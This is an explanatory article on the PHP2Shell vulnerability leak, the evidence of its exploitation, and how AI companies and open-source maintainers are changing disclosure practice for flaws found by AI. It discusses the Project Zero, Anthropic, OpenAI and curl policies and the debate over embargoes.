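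At least one outsider seems to have known about the flaws four days before the patch. On October 17, an Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to use them, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). The attacker came through a commercial anonymity network, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Whittaker suggests that the attacker either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

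An anonymous post on the Hacker News forum revealed the secret on October 20. Its author took it down, but screenshots had already spread. Calif accidentally published a video of the exploit working, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, wrote in his newsletter that people everywhere immediately began hunting for the flaws and trying to write proof-of-concept exploits. The maintainers moved the release up a day.

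Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, published it more than six hours before the official release at 14:00 UTC on October 21. Attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Exploit attempts had begun even before Chainguard published it. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that its decoys received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the official release. Amazon saw several apparent exploits about 12 hours before the release, and differences between them suggested more than one attacker. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and eventually millions.

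### Wrong advice during the leak

For most of a day, defenders knew PHP had a severe flaw but had no patch or official explanation. They shared whatever advice they could find. Daubois, who could read the unpublished advisories, later compared them with that advice.

The rumours were right that the flaws were severe and that everyone should patch at once. But the most repeated stopgap, switching off a single PHP setting, helped with only one of the two flaws. The temporary measure that the official advisory listed first for the other flaw appeared in none of the articles Daubois read. To anyone who didn't know how the flaw worked, that measure looked as if it would weaken security. Some of the other advice, such as blocking certain uploads before they reached PHP, was sound.

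This supports the defenders' case, but more for publishing instructions than for publishing exploits. Administrators needed the correct stopgap, which they could have applied without seeing a PoC. But a precise stopgap also shows attackers where to look, and the cohttp case suggests that a capable agent may need little more. Still, the maintainers had less to gain from staying quiet once the leak had prompted thousands of people to start searching.

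InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. More detail about the exploit would not have solved these problems.

### How much harm PHP2Shell did

Early reports disagreed sharply. On October 22 Poireault quoted Amazon as warning of broad exploitation. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that, on the same day, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they had seen no attempt succeed, and Germany's cybersecurity agency called the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Much of the disagreement arose because some companies called any attempt "exploitation". Many of the counts came from decoys, and OffSeq's decoys could not be broken into.

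Operators of Mirai, malware that takes over devices in bulk, had joined the attacks by October 23, but *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) still found no confirmed break-in. That day, Palo Alto Networks' research group linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the claim two days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on a decoy, but he had deliberately made it easy to break into, so his result proves that the exploit could work but not that it worked on ordinary servers.

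The best evidence of real damage came on October 29. The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, and another company, Dream, described a campaign that broke into 24 firewalls (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Palo Alto Networks made the firewalls (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*). The Hacker News, a publication separate from the forum where the leak began, puts the figure at 25 servers (2026, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*).

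Dream believes the attackers were Chinese. They narrowed some 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain full control. They only left a way back in on 22 of the 24 firewalls. From the other two, they went further into a network affiliated with the US government and took passwords and private keys. Dream recovered the attackers' tools and logs, which are much stronger evidence than a count of suspicious requests. But this is one company's account, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment.

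Most of these break-ins happened on October 23 and 24, so they don't contradict the officials who had seen none by October 22. Attackers made millions of attempts, but confirmed victims number in the dozens, although other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. The precautions were disruptive too. The UK took more than 30 government services offline, several other European governments closed websites, and Japanese banks went offline. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

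### Did the secrecy help?

Whittaker thinks withholding exploit details slows attackers more than it hinders defenders. He writes that the embargo largely held and that getting patches to the biggest hosts first probably prevented many break-ins. That is plausible, since a host that patched early was safe before the rush began. But he also says that the flaws were hard to exploit and that "we got lucky", which could also explain the absence of mass attacks. Nobody can know what would have happened without the embargo.

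We can learn more about withholding code from what happened after the patch. Researchers published proof-of-concept exploits within hours, and attackers tried them on Amazon's decoys almost immediately. No wave of break-ins like those after React2Shell followed, apparently because the published code did not work reliably across the many ways people set up PHP. McKee's own account of unskilled attackers would have predicted such a wave. The attackers in Dream's report used a private exploit tailored to one make of firewall. Dream thinks they developed it independently, but it relied on the same idea as the public ones, so the published work may still have helped them. Dream also found signs that they had used AI, including Claude Code and two Chinese models.

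Withholding a reliable exploit, by contrast, protects unpatched servers from people who cannot build their own, but only until someone else builds and publishes an equally reliable one. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, says his company has an exploit that works on standard PHP installations and gives full control of the server. The firm had not released it by late October. Two weeks after the patch, nearly 30 million servers still had not updated, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and PHP's maintainers issue no fixes for versions older than 8.2. The operators of these servers resemble the slow organization in the worked example, or one that never patches.

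## How do AI companies and software maintainers now handle bugs that AI finds?

Three days apart in November 2026, Google Project Zero and Anthropic announced that they would give software makers less time to fix flaws before publishing them. Both said AI had made it more likely that someone else would find the same flaw. OpenAI sets no deadline and decides case by case whom to tell and how much.

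### Deadlines at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google's Project Zero now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). This policy, which Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*, replaces the team's "90+30" rule, under which technical details came out 30 days after a timely fix. The window will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

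Under Project Zero's new policy, the date of the fix no longer affects the date of publication, as Owen (2026) points out in *What Project Zero's new disclosure clock means for you*. For now, this keeps details secret for longer when vendors patch quickly. If a vendor patches on day 20, the details come out on day 90, rather than on day 50 as they would have under the old rule. A vendor that patches on day 85 gets five days between patch and publication instead of 30. A similar fixed date in 2020 did not noticeably speed up patches.

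Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets shorter disclosure windows that start sooner for bugs the company reports on or after January 1, 2027. It makes exceptions for hard-to-update software, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new windows don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results straight to their maintainers.

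OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is looser. The company does not commit to strict timelines and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It lists several exceptions and reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether.

| | Anthropic | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix before publication | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others (previously 90) | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | No fixed time |
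| Wait for full details after a patch | 30 days (previously 45) | None beyond the deadline (previously 30 days) | No fixed time |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days under Google's long-standing rule | May publish without consent |
| Maintainer does not respond | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days (previously 30) | Publishes at the deadline | May publish or tell authorities |

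Google and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details of the bug. Google's Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting achieves little and gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic's own tests in June support her argument, because Mythos Preview built exploits from patches within hours. But waiting still protects users from attackers who can only run code that others wrote. Anthropic continues to wait, either to protect those users or out of caution.

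Silvanovich also gives an administrative reason. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed or deserves extra time.

### Announcing that a report exists

In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero also announces each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis hoped this would alert companies that build other people's components into their own products. Big Sleep, an AI bug-hunting project that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, joined the trial.

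These notices may reveal more than Willis intended, though he did not expect them to help attackers. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, and 30 of them were in Apple's image-handling code. Although a single notice reveals little, 30 about the same code show an attacker with an AI agent where to search, and the cohttp case suggests that an agent sometimes needs only a rough idea.

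### OpenAI's five stages

In October, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its work on PHP2Shell. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways round the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a stopgap, and a security vendor might write rules that block attacks.
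3. Responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the plans for publication are firm, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

OpenAI suggests who should get details of a flaw before it is public, based on what each organization does to protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only what its job requires, which may be a working exploit or just a few log entries that reveal an attack. A security vendor could therefore have an exploit well before the public learns that the flaw exists. The group would reconsider its timetable if details leaked, attacks began, a public patch revealed the flaw or work on the fix stalled.

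Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports this way because it has found that embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. OpenAI's plan to apply the same criteria to comparable organizations addresses the inconsistency, but PHP2Shell leaked before the official patch. The choice of whether to share reports this way will come up often. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, as researchers use AI to audit code that many products share (Moussouris, 2026, *PHP2Shell: Multiparty Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*).

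### The rediscovery argument

Anthropic says that 90-day disclosure windows date from a time when people wrote fixes at human speed and rarely found the same bug independently. Now, if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users only until somebody else finds it.

How much a shorter disclosure window helps depends on how often other people find the same flaw. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone else finds a particular flaw. The chance that someone has found it after n days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the figures are 3% and 9%, and shortening the window helps much less. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common, but gives no figure.

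The other evidence is mostly individual cases. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone order from an online shop for free. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026). Three groups found the PHP2Shell type of flaw within weeks of one another. But the shop flaw was probably easy to find, and researchers who search a program with a thousand flaws may find different ones.

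Rediscovery is a good reason to fix a flaw sooner but a weaker reason to publish one that has no fix, because publication exposes the flaw to every attacker when perhaps only one knew about it. Shorter deadlines help users only if they make vendors work faster, or if users can protect themselves without a patch.

### Should maintainers refuse embargoes?

Some maintainers would go further than the AI companies. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects. In an April post to the oss-security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) said he was tempted to assume that anyone could find the flaws researchers find with language models, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that AI services might train on what maintainers typed into them while fixing a secret flaw, and later reveal it to other users.

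The Linux developer Willy Tarreau had already predicted the end of embargoes. In the same thread, Tarreau (2026) argued that users stay exposed for as long as maintainers wait, and that a determined attacker could find the same flaws by running a small model several times. He now merges and releases fixes promptly instead of holding them under embargo, but removes unneeded details from the public notes on each change.

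Bachmeyer (2026), also in the thread, wanted maintainers to treat AI-found flaws as already public. He quoted Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team, who had seen several independent groups report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bachmeyer pointed out that if one of those groups had been criminals, the maintainers would have learned of the flaw from an attack.

Stanley passed on three objections from colleagues. The first was that some AI companies promise business customers not to train on their data. The second was that new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than his projects' maximum embargo of 90 days. The third was that AI searches take time and money, so saying that someone else could repeat one amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

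The last objection is weaker now, because OpenAI's run on Linux cost about $1,280 per flaw, which many criminal groups could afford. It still partly applies to a particular flaw that is hard to find, since an attacker might pay for a long search and find something else. A contributor posting from a software vendor's address objected that public reports help attackers and put more pressure on maintainers. That vendor had sent about a dozen AI-found flaws to one project without hearing that any were duplicates, though Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer such reports.

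Stanley gave the practical problems of secrecy as much weight as the chance that others would find the same bugs. His teams had so many private reports that they were breaking embargoes by accident, and working in public would let more people help. He decided to reserve embargoes for cases that need them.

### Dirty Frag and the case for coordination

A Linux flaw called Dirty Frag soon tested these arguments. The Decoder reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributions, the groups that package Linux for users, to keep the flaw secret for five days so that they could release patches together. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

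Opponents of embargoes can fairly say that even five days was too long. Once third parties rediscovered the flaw, Kim could no longer control whether it stayed secret, but they exposed users by publishing it. If they had contacted the distributions instead, users might have had a patch before most attackers knew of the flaw. A week earlier, another team had published a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which it had found in a one-hour AI scan, so many people may already have been looking for similar flaws.

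Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, defends coordinated disclosure. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. A fuller Spanish version of the argument, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains that after someone finds a flaw, experts still need time and clear information to confirm it, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do.

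Defenders can use advance notice of a flaw to prepare protections before it becomes public. In November, the security company Semgrep learned of a serious flaw within a day of its planned announcement, added protections to its product and wrote notices for customers. Another company then disclosed the flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026), written by a veteran hacker who works for Semgrep, blames companies that want to be first with a headline. Semgrep's work helped only its own customers, and everyone else had to wait for the patch.

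Red Hat's argument is strongest for a flaw that many organizations must fix at once, such as Dirty Frag, and weaker for a minor flaw in one project, where few people need to prepare and keeping it secret takes up volunteers' time.

### FFmpeg, curl and the burden on volunteers

FFmpeg, a largely volunteer project whose code many programs use to play video, clashed publicly with Google in late 2025. Google had reported a flaw that its AI found in the code for a video format from a 1995 LucasArts game. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, but complained that one of the world's richest companies was sending volunteers obscure bugs with a deadline. They wanted Google to send patches or money as well.

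Google Project Zero says that it often suggests a patch and works with maintainers on difficult ones. It defends deadlines by arguing that vendors were slow to fix flaws without them. That argument suits a company like Apple better than it suits volunteers, who may lack the time. If Big Sleep adopts Project Zero's new windows, as it adopted the 2025 trial, projects like FFmpeg will have a 30-day window starting in 2028. Anthropic has accepted more of the complaint, promising to include a patch or stopgap where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports.

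Google has since had the same trouble. In October 2026, it temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and servers, first had a problem with poor AI bug reports. It stopped paying rewards for bugs in January 2026, and reports fell substantially for a while. Then they rose again, and this time many were good. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes on the blog that carries *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that researchers now use AI "extensively and effectively". Good reports still take work to handle, and curl accepted no reports in July so its maintainers could rest.

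AI companies have responded by checking findings before they reach maintainers. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers do this review, and SecurityWeek lists curl among the early participants. The quality of AI findings at curl has varied. In May, Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's team accepted just one, which was low severity. In September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, and the team moved its next release forward by two weeks.

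Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Under its disclosure policy, the project keeps high and critical ones private until a release with the fix is almost ready, and tells Linux distributions about them at most seven days before the release. Stenberg says more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high" severity. He hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. Researchers using AI already search curl's fixes for mistakes as soon as the project announces them. He admits attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the less severe flaws.

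The curl team merges such a fix as soon as it works but normally makes a release only every eight weeks, so a fix could be public for most of that time before users can install it.

In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to copy curl's policy. Under an embargo, he says, maintainers cannot use their public code store, their automatic tests or most of their volunteer reviewers, and they must keep track of who knows what about each flaw. They now face this perhaps a hundred times a month, often unpaid. He expects openness to help but calls this speculation. The policy is only weeks old, so it has no track record.

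### Writing a patch and getting it installed

If AI could fix flaws as quickly as it finds them, publishing details would carry much less risk. The best-known test of this idea was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws in the August 2025 final and patched 43 of them. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws.

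Those results are impressive, but the planted flaws may have been unusually easy. Stenberg found the ones in curl "rather straight forward". In several cases, the organizers had added a made-up protocol to curl and put an obvious mistake in the protocol's code. Stenberg also says that the patches AI tools offer help but are usually not complete fixes.

AI can now write patches on a far larger scale. OpenAI generated them for all 948 flaws that its model found in Linux. Competitions can score patches automatically, but the maintainers of a real project must decide whether to accept each one. They have to check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and then include it in a release. Distributors may also have to adapt it for older versions before users can install it.

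These steps can take months even for serious flaws. Anthropic says some of the high- and critical-severity flaws it reported have passed its old 90-day deadline and are still not public. It is giving their maintainers 30 more days before it publishes the reports.

Large companies may also struggle with the new deadlines. Of 57 flaws from 2026 that Project Zero listed as resolved by November 3, vendors had dealt with 19 within 30 days and 36 within 60. They had a 90-day deadline and might have moved faster under a shorter one. Fixes for FreeType, an open-source font library, took four days at most, while many of Samsung's took more than 70. Six other flaws were overdue, and five of them were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

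For 46 of the 57, the team did not know when the fix first reached a user's device. OpenAI has asked for ideas about getting fixes onto devices, including whether governments or operators should use a flaw to break into and patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. Anyone who did so would need a reliable exploit and would have to keep it from attackers until the patching was finished.
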